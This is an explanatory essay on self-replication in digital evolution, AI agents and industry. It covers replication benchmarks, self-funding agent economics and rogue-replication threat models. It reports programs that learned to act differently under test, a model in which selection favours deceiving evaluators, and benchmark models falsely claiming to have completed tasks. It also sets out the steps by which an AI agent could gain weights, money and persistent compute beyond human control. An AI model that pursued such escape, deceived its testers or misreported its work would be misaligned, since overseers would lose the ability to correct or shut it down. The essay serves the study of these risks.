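Users need only fairly modest control over copying to keep helpers from dying out, but they need nearly complete control to eliminate a variant that is much better at copying itself. In the last row, spreaders would still make up about 19% of the population if users controlled 90% of copying. A stronger preference for helpers barely lowers the control needed to eliminate good spreaders. When b is 10, raising a from 2 to 10 lowers it only from 95% to 91%.

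The values in the table are illustrative, and the model treats u as fixed. In practice, u would depend on who controls the computers. If spreaders gained hardware faster than people added it for approved systems, u would fall with each generation, and a population that began under firm control could escape that control. The model also assumes that users prefer helpers. If they prefer spreaders, perhaps because spreaders seem more useful, a is less than 1 and helpers die out no matter how much of the copying users control.

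### What digital evolution shows

Researchers have studied populations of self-copying programs since long before modern AI. Tom Ray, an ecologist, built Tierra around 1990. He wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and released it into a virtual computer, where its descendants mutated and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no goal. Parasites soon evolved, including one of only 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying itself and used its neighbours' code instead. Some programs also came to benefit each other, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

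Avida, a later system, also starts with a handwritten ancestor, but it gives extra running time to programs that carry out calculations, so the experimenter acts partly as a breeder. This kind of control can fail. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each new mutant in a separate environment and removing those that copied too quickly. Copying speeds rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and stop copying there.

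Both systems began with a replicator that someone had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether replicators could arise without anyone writing one. The team, from Google and the University of Chicago, filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split it in two. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but the researchers never scored, added or removed programs.

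Self-replicating programs came to dominate in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. To find out why, the researchers varied the conditions.

- With no random mutation, replicators arose about as often. When the researchers also fixed the pattern of pairings, so that no new randomness entered, they arose in roughly half of runs.
- When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so few could have been present in the random code at the start.
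- When the researchers added one handwritten replicator at the start, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Most early replicators probably die out by accident, since a partner's code can overwrite them.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. The programming language made a large difference. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

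*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares this result with Nils Barricelli's earlier work, in which self-copying patterns of numbers also arose from simple local rules without a designer. Programs can therefore begin to replicate without being intelligent and without anyone intending it.

These experiments are weaker evidence about whether AI systems would escape human control. In the soup, every program can freely run and overwrite its neighbours, whereas real computers restrict both. A 10-gigabyte language model is also more than 150 million times as long as a program in the soup, so nothing like it would appear by chance. The more likely danger is that people build the intelligent system and give it the means to copy itself.

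### How domestication could fail

Breeders can select only on what they observe, so an AI might pass its tests by hiding selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, and that a Darwinian account would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers responding. The first reply works against the idea of an AI that schemes from the start, but Ofria's programs had no motives. They evolved to behave differently under test because variants that did so left more copies.

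Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, shows how this could happen in AI. In his model, AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each one receives. Fitness may not rise, since every program might design a slightly worse successor. But it does rise to its highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy that only makes exact copies of itself. Developers could easily meet the second condition by storing a successful model and running it again unchanged.

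Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive the people who judge it. In the model, selection pushes both to their maximum. He suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, although programs could still score well on a test without doing what it was meant to measure. The model's result depends on the strong simplifying assumptions that capability and deception develop independently and that programs neither communicate nor respond to each other's behaviour. If deceptive programs were harder to improve, for example, the two traits might not rise together.

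Breeders may also select for things that harm them as a group. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who can work without AI, use it to complement their own work, or let it replace that work. Both ways of using AI do better than using none, but people who let AI replace their work can take over a population of those who use it as a complement. In separate simulations, groups that began with some early adopters of complementary AI did worse at first than groups that began with substitution, but overtook them after 18 generations of learning because they had kept more variety. Each person's best choice can therefore leave the group worse off. The model describes how human habits evolve, but those habits determine which AI systems get copied.

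*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a similar kind of selection with 512 simulated users, each of whom runs an AI assistant. Users who do badly tend to copy the choice of model and the instructions of those who do better. The population keeps fluctuating around a favoured combination and never settles. The paper presents this as showing where the pressures lead, and does not forecast how quickly a real population would get there.

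Shared weights help the people breeding AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that the running copies of a model also share infrastructure, so a single failure can affect them all. When a whole lineage shares the same risk, selection favours the type with the highest average logarithm of growth, which can differ from the type with the highest average growth. Suppose one model doubles its number of copies in every generation. Another triples its copies nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it causes a scandal and people withdraw every copy. The second model's copies multiply by 2.7 per generation on average, compared with 2 for the first model, but it dies out as soon as it causes a scandal. The power to recall a whole model can therefore lead to selection against harmful behaviour, provided people detect the harm and can reach every copy.

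That power would disappear if AI systems went feral, Boudry and Friederich's term for domesticated animals that escape and breed without human control. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing power and money. When they wrote, developers still decided which systems to build, release and withdraw, so the share u in the model above was close to 1. How far u could fall depends partly on whether AI systems can copy themselves to new machines and pay to keep running.

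Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI would evolve blindly even if it were autonomous, because a highly intelligent system would have little reason to leave its own development to chance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) also distinguishes agent-directed evolution from Darwinian selection among existing variants and from Lamarckian evolution, in which later systems inherit what earlier ones have learned. But selection can still act between lineages when each one plans its own development. If a thousand AI systems designed their own successors and ten of them aimed to expand, those ten could come to hold most of the computing power. To prevent this, the others would have to restrain them, or people would have to keep control of the hardware.

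## Can AI systems copy and support themselves?

AI systems can already copy themselves and start the copies running in controlled tests. Published trials provide much less evidence that AI systems can earn enough to pay for the computers those copies need. Today, people can stop most AI agents by no longer paying for their servers, but this would not stop an agent that paid for its own.

The word "self-replication" covers abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. Copying a file is the simplest, because a program that can read its own weights can duplicate them. Running the copy also takes enough computing power and the software that lets the model act. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which is more than the combined fast memory of three NVIDIA Rubin processors. Sustaining a population is harder still, because the copies must keep paying for their computing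 and replace the ones people shut down.

Reports that an AI has replicated itself usually mean that it made a running copy. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier experiments often left out persistence and the cost of computing. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a population of copies could last.

### What RepliBench measures

In AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark from 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute divides replication into four component abilities:

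- obtaining weights, which means extracting the model's own weights from the systems that hold them
- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
- replicating onto compute, which means setting up a working copy on another machine
- persistence, which means keeping access to that machine for long periods without coming back under human control.

AISI tested these abilities with 20 families of tasks in isolated environments, using simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where it could. It scored models by "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts scores about 52%. In the real world, a failed attempt might alert someone and prevent further attempts.

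The best of the seven models scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models did well on tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as renting a server or making a cryptocurrency payment. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But they all failed the kind of identity check that banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running reliably or to extract model weights protected by realistic defences.

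Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. Some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, while others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on. AISI concludes from the benchmark that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them might still be unable to combine them.

### From under 5% to over 60%

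Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row undetected. If each of four steps had a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed only 13% of the time. The leading models were also much better at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing copies and keeping them running, so their average score overstates how close they were to replicating. But many copies could try at once, and only one would need to succeed.

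A high score also doesn't show that a model would try to replicate without instructions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* makes this distinction and says AISI had seen no evidence of models doing so. Two other projects study this tendency more directly by giving agents ordinary work on a cluster of servers. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), the work includes keeping a service available and balancing its load, and making extra copies can be a sensible way to do this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a threat of termination, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the agents' services to free up resources. These designs matter because an agent could make more copies than its operator wanted without any wish to escape.

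In May 2026, the American organisation Palisade Research reported what it called the first demonstration of AI models copying themselves onto other computers without human help, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the most powerful models currently need too many resources to spread this way. His objection applies less to smaller models and will weaken if they become more capable.

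### Obstacles to persistence

Raizada and colleagues tested how well models keep a copy running after making it. They gave eight models five tasks, which included copying their own code into a folder, setting a program to restart on a schedule, and copying code into a neighbouring test environment. Models passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations (65%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each passed two.

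SOCK grades replication and persistence from 0 to 5. The models reached level 2 on each, the highest level the tasks tested, so the results don't show how the models would perform at the harder levels, which include spreading across a network.

One obstacle was wasted time and resources. SOCK's overall score counts speed and low resource use as well as success, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing every task, apparently because it was slow and went over budget on two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place although it passed only two tasks. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which models can replicate, but efficiency would matter a great deal to an agent that paid for its own computing.

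Memory was another obstacle. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at a time, and its decisions get worse as that space fills with irrelevant or mistaken material. Copies in longer chains would also have to communicate and agree on what to do, which would create new ways to fail and make detection more likely. Raizada and colleagues tested only one generation of copying and left out buying computing power because it was too complicated to simulate.

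### When a copy can pay for more copies

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a population of agents to sustain itself without a human sponsor. An agent's expected income must cover its running costs, including the cost of failed attempts. The agents must also start new copies faster than people take existing ones down, because even a profitable agent stops when its server does if it can't copy itself.

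A single formula combines the two conditions:

R = (y − c) · L / K

Here R is the expected number of offspring per copy, y is a copy's income per hour, c is its running cost per hour, L is its expected lifetime in hours, and K is the cost of starting a new copy. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1, as with the reproduction number of a disease.

Suppose each copy earns $1 an hour more than it spends, and a new copy costs $500 to start. Copies must then last 500 hours on average, or about three weeks, to replace themselves. If they last 400 hours, they leave 0.8 offspring each and the population declines, while at 1,000 hours they leave 2 each and it grows.

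If people remove a constant fraction 1/L of all copies per hour, the formula also gives the population's growth rate. Each copy pays for (y − c)/K new copies per hour, so the population grows at a rate of (y − c)/K − 1/L per hour. With a lifetime L of 1,000 hours, the population grows by 0.1% an hour and doubles about every 29 days. With a 400-hour lifetime, it halves about every 58 days.

Qu and colleagues cite the AI company MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. At that cost, a copy that earned $2 an hour would have a surplus of $1 an hour. The table shows how changes to the 1,000-hour example affect R.

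| Change to the example | R |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 |
| Income falls from $2 to $1.50 an hour | 1.0 |
| The creator takes half the surplus | 1.0 |
| Copies last 400 hours instead of 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Starting a copy costs $50 instead of $500 | 20 |

A 25% fall in income is enough to stop the growth, because running costs stay the same and the surplus halves. Income could easily fall as the copies multiply and compete for the same jobs. The creator's share also affects growth, since Qu and colleagues expect the first such agents to send money back to their developers. The start-up cost has a large effect and is hard to estimate. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical freelance coding agent whose creator gives it $50 and then leaves it to operate alone.

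The formula assumes that a copy's savings outlast it, for example in a wallet all the copies share. If each copy had to save $500 alone and lost its savings when people shut it down, a 1,000-hour lifetime would give about 1.5 offspring instead of 2, and the break-even lifetime would rise from 500 hours to about 720. Seizing agents' money could therefore slow their growth even if nobody could find all their servers.

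### What agents have earned

Few published trials report both income and costs, so estimates of R are rough. The most systematic evidence on income probably comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators count a result as a success if it is at least as good as the professional's work.

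When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale AI valued these successes at $1,720, compared with the $143,991 that people had earned for all 240 projects. Eight months later, the best agent succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. *Can AI agents replace freelancers* (Yanakiev, 2026) found that the top score was still 15.8% on 7 September 2026.

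Manus's successful work was worth an average of about $7 per project attempted. If each newer success is worth about as much as one of Manus's, that average has risen to roughly $45. An agent that costs $1 an hour to run could then spend about 45 hours on each attempt before losing money.

This calculation makes self-support look closer than it is. It assumes that clients would keep giving work to an agent that fails more than five times in six, and that the best agents cost only $1 an hour. Brand and Burnham (2026) also note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A real freelancer has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with complaints.

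Trials with real customers have had mixed results. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff persuaded the model to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, later gave an AI agent a shop in the city called Andon Market. It had taken only $2,000 in revenue by the time *When an AI agent opens a new store* appeared. One of the people behind the shop said that the agent could do each task separately but might lack the strategic ability to make a profit. But PYMNTS reported in May 2026 that business "boomed" at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs had handed to an agent. A busy café can still lose money, and a company run by people provided the premises for both Andon Labs businesses.

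Online work is more relevant to replication because a copy can do it from any server. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn user's claim that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is about $1.19 an hour if it ran continuously. If each copy cost $500 to start and $1 an hour to run, it would have to work for about 2,600 hours, or more than three months, to earn enough to start another. A second agent publishing posts for the same market might also earn less than the first.

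The only account that gives both income and spending shows a heavy loss. samiopenlife's *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog written in the voice of an AI agent, reports $2,370 of spending and $50 of income. That is a loss of about $1.22 an hour over 79 days, so R would be negative and the agent would need a sponsor. Nobody appears to have verified the figures.

AI agents can also earn income through cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, an early example, is a chatbot that manages its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, although controlling assets does not necessarily mean an agent can legally own them. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents rely on issuing meme coins, tokens whose value depends largely on attention. Copies of an agent would find it hard to earn as much this way, since the thousandth chatbot with a token is unlikely to attract as much attention as the first.

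### Rogue replication

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, uses the term "rogue replication" for a threat model in which agents multiply outside human control. The agents might escape from a developer, or someone might release them deliberately. They would then obtain money, buy computing power and run more copies of themselves, until they were too numerous and scattered for anyone to shut them all down.

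In a scenario based on *AI 2027*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 after the release of a capable open-source model. They reach about 100,000 copies by November, with 70% of them trying to earn income. To grow from one copy to 100,000 in five months, the population would have to double about every nine days, roughly three times as fast as in the example above. If people released many agents separately, each population could grow more slowly. The scenario is a forecast, and the earnings in published trials are far too low to support that rate of growth.

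The threat model depends on someone wanting to start such a population, and people are already trying to build self-funding agents. COAI Research's *Position* describes Automaton, an open-source project whose developers say that it can copy itself and that it stops existing if it cannot pay. Qu and colleagues add that some people might release agents as an experiment or for ideological reasons, and fear of legal liability may not deter them.

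Earning an income is a more serious problem. A rogue agent would have to compete with legal copies of the same model or a better one, whose owners can open bank accounts, build a reputation and rent computers in bulk. If competition pushed prices down towards the legal copies' running costs, a rogue agent with higher costs would make no profit. Qu and colleagues reply that agents need to be profitable only in a few narrow fields, or only some of the time. They also warn that crime could pay better than honest work, although it would give companies and police a stronger reason to shut the agents down.

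The agents might also not survive long enough. One that uses a developer's model over the internet stops working when the developer closes its account. An agent that runs its own weights avoids this, but it needs a model whose weights are public or stolen. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so this requirement may delay rogue agents more than it limits them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating adversaries. An agent would need those skills to survive while people were trying to remove it.

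Qu and colleagues argue that central control can reduce the number of such agents but cannot prevent them from existing. Displacement, however, depends on how many there are. If R is 0.8, each release leads to an average of five agents, including the original, before the line dies out. People could keep releasing new agents, but the population would stay roughly in proportion to the number of releases.

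That protection could disappear without much warning. If copies earn $2 an hour and last 400 hours, cutting their running costs from $1 to 50 cents an hour raises R from 0.8 to 1.2, and a population that had always died out would begin to grow. The population still couldn't grow faster than the supply of computers, which it would have to rent or take from people until machines could build computers themselves.

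## Can machines rebuild the industry they run on?

The world's industry already makes all of its own equipment, but only with human workers. No factory has yet built a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Published estimates suggest that if robots could do the workers' jobs, an automated economy could double in size every year or two, whereas today's economy takes decades to double. These estimates model an economy that doesn't exist, and their most important assumption is that robots will be able to do nearly all physical work.

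### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. Sceptics argued that no machine could, because it would need a description of itself. The description would be one of the machine's parts, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Freitas and Gilbreath report this objection in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), along with a common belief that machines can only make things simpler than themselves.

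Von Neumann's design avoids the endless series by giving the machine four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in turn and puts the new description into the new machine
- a stored description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

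The first three parts are A, B and C, and d(X) is the description of X. The constructor A reads d(A + B + C) and builds new copies of A, B and C. The copier B copies d(A + B + C). The controller C inserts that copy into the new machine and switches the machine on, so the offspring has all four parts. The description covers A, B and C but not itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can copy a page in any language.

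The machine has to both carry out the instructions in its description and copy them. If it only carried them out, its offspring would have no description and could build nothing. Copying them without carrying them out would produce instructions but no machine. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading genes to make proteins and copying the whole molecule before they divide. Von Neumann presented his design in 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

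In the best-known version, the machine moves around in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts, throws back any that its instructions don't call for, and joins the rest together. Von Neumann later moved the problem to a grid of identical cells, each in one of 29 states, where he could prove that reproduction was possible.

His proof removes the logical objection, but both versions assume that the building materials are already available. If the parts are complex enough, reproduction becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

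### A factory on the Moon

Closure, the fraction of its own parts that a self-replicating system can make from raw materials, measures how far the system is from that trivial case. The best-known attempt to design a system with high closure came from a 1980 NASA summer study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath. A rocket would land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Its robots would melt lunar soil into paving, dig up more soil for a chemical plant, and assemble the resulting parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed would be 120 metres across and make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy.

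The team assumed both the mass and the replication time. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. It then estimated the mass of each component and got a total of 63 to 146 tonnes, a range that includes the original figure. Its estimates of the power required ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, so the design was still very rough.

The study distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information. A factory lacks information closure if people have to direct it, even if it makes all its own parts. Advanced AI would help most with information closure and less with closure of matter. Earlier studies had put closure of matter at 90–96% for space factories, but those factories made other products and didn't copy themselves. The remaining 4–10% consisted of "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which would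 have to come from Earth.

The imports needed for each copy are

imports = (1 − closure) × mass of the system

A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure must therefore import 4 tonnes per copy. Each imported tonne supports 25 tonnes of new factory, which is a good return on an expensive rocket launch. But if the number of factories doubles every year, so do the imports. After ten doublings, one factory would become 1,024, and those built in the last year alone would need 2,048 tonnes of imported parts. If Earth sent only 4 tonnes a year, the system would gain one factory a year instead of growing exponentially.

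| Closure | Imports per 100-tonne copy | Copies that 100 tonnes of imports allow |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 25 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 1,000 |

The last few per cent of closure are the hardest to achieve. The NASA team calculated that a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 tonnes of lunar soil for each tonne of machinery to supply all its own materials. A factory designed around 18 elements would need only 45 tonnes. Either factory could reach 90% closure with 14 tonnes or less. Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein also settle for partial closure in their design for a partially self-replicating space probe, which would make its simpler parts from local material but not its microchips.

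The study also says that the lunar factory's output could match that of all human industry after 18 years. That figure depends on whether the factories cooperate. If each one spends a year building its own replica, there are about 131,000 after 18 working years. If they all work together on one new factory at a time, so that each starts contributing sooner, there are about 37 million. In the study's table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night.

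### Marinko's furnace linings

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist based in Sweden, thinks designs like this pass over the hardest step. His example in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) is refractories, the heat-resistant materials that line furnaces. Making refractories requires a hot furnace, which needs a refractory lining too. A small seed factory would have to start this loop from unsorted rock, and Marinko knows of no study that has worked through it as an actual industrial process. The NASA design includes a kiln for refractories, but only as a box in a diagram, and he asks for more than that.

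He makes a similar point about wire insulation. Nearly all of it is plastic made by the petrochemical industry, which depends on carbon that living things concentrated over hundreds of millions of years. Glass and ceramic insulation exist, but they are brittle and hard to apply to thin wires.

Readers suggested ways around the problem, and Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, accepts some of them. A magnetic field can heat and suspend a lump of metal at the same time, so the molten metal never touches a lining. He agrees this would work for the metallic nickel-iron found in some asteroids. It would waste energy, because a lining also keeps heat in. A one-tonne ball of molten iron would radiate very roughly 300 kilowatts, so keeping it molten for an hour or two would take about as much energy as melting it. A reflective shell would reduce the loss, and sunlight is plentiful in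 space, so Marinko doesn't base his argument on energy.

He bases it mainly on chemistry. Most iron in rock is bound to oxygen, and removing the oxygen requires a hot, corrosive environment inside a container. Steelmakers can do this without melting the ore, but the long furnaces they use also have linings. Other readers proposed starting with crude tools and using them to make better ones, as people did, or stripping oxygen from rock with beams of hydrogen. The replies contain ideas but not the worked process he asked for.

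One reader with industry experience thought that researchers could solve the refractory problem in a decade or two. Marinko calls this a fair estimate and considers microchips the harder problem. His objection is also about probes that carry their whole industry with them. It is a good reason to doubt that a small seed could start an industry on an asteroid, but machine life on Earth could begin with everything that people have built, including furnaces that can bake the linings for new ones.

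### Growth in its simplest form

Freitas and Gilbreath point out that Earth's industrial economy, including its human workers, can already make every machine it uses. Nobody knows how small such an economy could be and still supply all its own needs. This minimum size wouldn't matter for an automated economy that grew out of the existing one, because it would start at full size and need only a replacement for human labour.

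How fast it grew would then depend on how quickly equipment can produce more equipment. Let K be the value of all productive capital, such as factories, mines, power stations and robots. Let Y be what this capital produces in a year, after subtracting the materials and energy it uses up. If the economy reinvests a share s of Y, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

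g = s · (Y / K) − δ

Suppose each dollar of capital produces 83 cents a year, the economy reinvests all of it, and 10% of capital wears out annually. Capital then grows at a rate of 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73 per year and doubles every ln 2 / 0.73 = 0.95 years.

| Output per dollar of capital | Share reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.83 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.95 years |
| $0.83 | 50% | 0.315 | 2.2 years |
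| $0.48 | 100% | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| $0.48 | 50% | 0.14 | 5 years |
| $0.48 | 20% | −0.004 | Capital shrinks slightly |

The lower figure of 48 cents is roughly the ratio for American manufacturing in 2022. The last row resembles today's economy, in which people consume about four-fifths of output and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Investing more now makes little sense because extra factories would have no workers. Robots would remove that limit, and growth could then rise a great deal without any new inventions. How much output people would still consume depends partly on who owns the machines.

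### A three-stage estimate

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note they describe as rough, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each person advice. They estimate that this would double each worker's output, that better management would triple the output of firms, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round to about ten. This one-time gain is probably generous, because the threefold estimate assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best ones, and some of the best firms may simply have better equipment or locations.

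In the second stage, robots replace the workers and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first uses the 48-cent ratio for American manufacturing, which suggests about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night and be better managed.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Assuming a robot working around the clock could do the work of six people, it would produce $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also requires new factories, and the price of a robot covers only a small part of a factory's cost, since each factory makes robots for years. Including the factories raises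 the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one. The appendix containing these calculations ends with a less definite estimate of "a few years".

They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take half a year each, then a quarter, and so on. These times add up to six years, at which point the formula gives an infinite number of robots. Some physical limit must therefore stop this acceleration sooner, but the calculation can't show when.

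Davidson and Hadshar estimate one such limit from sunlight. Five percent of the solar energy reaching Earth could power about 10^14 robots using 100 watts each, a billion times as many as have been built. Extrapolating cost trends over that range gives a final doubling time of a few days under their cautious assumption, a few hours under their middle one, and less than a second under their most aggressive. No factory could rebuild itself in a second, so the extrapolation is poor evidence even for the slower figures. For the third stage, in which very small machines do most of the building, they rely on a comparison with living things.

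### Binder's input-output tables

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data to estimate growth in the second stage. Binder starts from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity that aluminium smelters need. Other tables record each industry's buildings and equipment.

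*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first post in his series on the subject, sets out the method, which also goes back to von Neumann. In simplified notation, the calculation looks for the fastest growth rate g at which

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. The first term on the right is what the industries use up in production, the second is what replaces worn-out equipment, and the third is the new equipment they need to grow. With a single industry, the equation reduces to the simple formula above with everything reinvested. With hundreds, solving it also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, which is largely machinery, metals and construction. Industries that don't help to make equipment drop out, so whether AI can replace lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect the result.

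Binder then adds the cost of replacing workers. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body working almost continuously replaces about four full-time workers, and that one server with eight AI processors can do the thinking for 130. The growth rate is then 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years, if factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and 0.95 a year, a doubling time of nine months, if they never stop. Both figures allow for construction delays and poorer ores. Without those allowances, and at today's factory hours, the doubling time is just over two years even if robots and computing are ten times as expensive.

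The present economy couldn't grow this fast straight away because, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. He also finds that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. This is faster than the rate in the corresponding row of the table above, probably because he halves only the output left after replacing worn-out equipment.

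The method is more reliable than the robot's payback time because it counts whole supply chains. Binder reports similar results for other rich countries, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that the true limit is higher, partly because an economy without workers could drop the buildings and services that exist only for them. But the tables can't show whether robots will be able to do the work. Binder notes that current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. His growth rates apply only once machines can also build a steelworks and keep it running.

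### Faster replicators in nature

Physics allows complicated objects to copy themselves much faster than once a year. Davidson and Hadshar note that some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. They consider rats the most cautious comparison, because rats have brains and are strong enough to handle objects.

Rats, however, eat food that other organisms made, so they resemble von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts. Plants are a fairer comparison for a factory that starts from raw materials. Some duckweeds, tiny plants that float on ponds, can double in about two days using only sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals.

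A factory may not be able to copy what lets duckweeds and bacteria reproduce so fast. They are small, and small objects have more surface for their volume. The surface-to-volume ratio of a cube with sides of length L is 6/L, so a cube the width of a bacterium has about a million times as much surface per unit of volume as a cube one metre across. It can therefore take in materials and lose heat much faster for its size. Cells also build their proteins from about 20 kinds of amino acid, which drift into place in water, while a factory needs thousands of different materials and has to move them around.

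Marinko adds that a cell needs no vacuum and no bearings accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. A species can also survive losing most of its offspring, whereas a factory has to deliver particular products on time. Evolution took billions of years to produce the design of a bacterium, but a bacterium can copy that design in under an hour with very few errors, so he goes too far when he says that biology gave up speed and precision.

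The third stage would need machines that multiply as fast as small organisms and also build large, precise objects. Cells can build large things, including whales, but a whale takes years to mature. Organisms show that annual doubling is far slower than physical limits allow, but they don't show that machines able to make steel or microchips could double in weeks.

### Chips, energy and ore

A shortage of microchips could slow growth long before any such limit. Chips make up a small part of the economy's capital, so Binder's model treats them as easy to expand. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that chip production is too complex, and its lead times too long, for more money to double it every year. Binder replied that producers could offset long delays by building more plants at once, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger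 industries in his data.

Long lead times matter more in a fast-growing economy. If everything else doubles every year, a chip plant that takes three years to build has to be planned for an economy eight times as large as today's. The number of chips needed depends on how much computation it takes to match a brain, which is unsettled. Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate, at which about 10 million processors could do the thinking of America's roughly 160 million workers. That number looks manageable for today's industry. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the same work would take a billion processors, and chips would be a serious obstacle.

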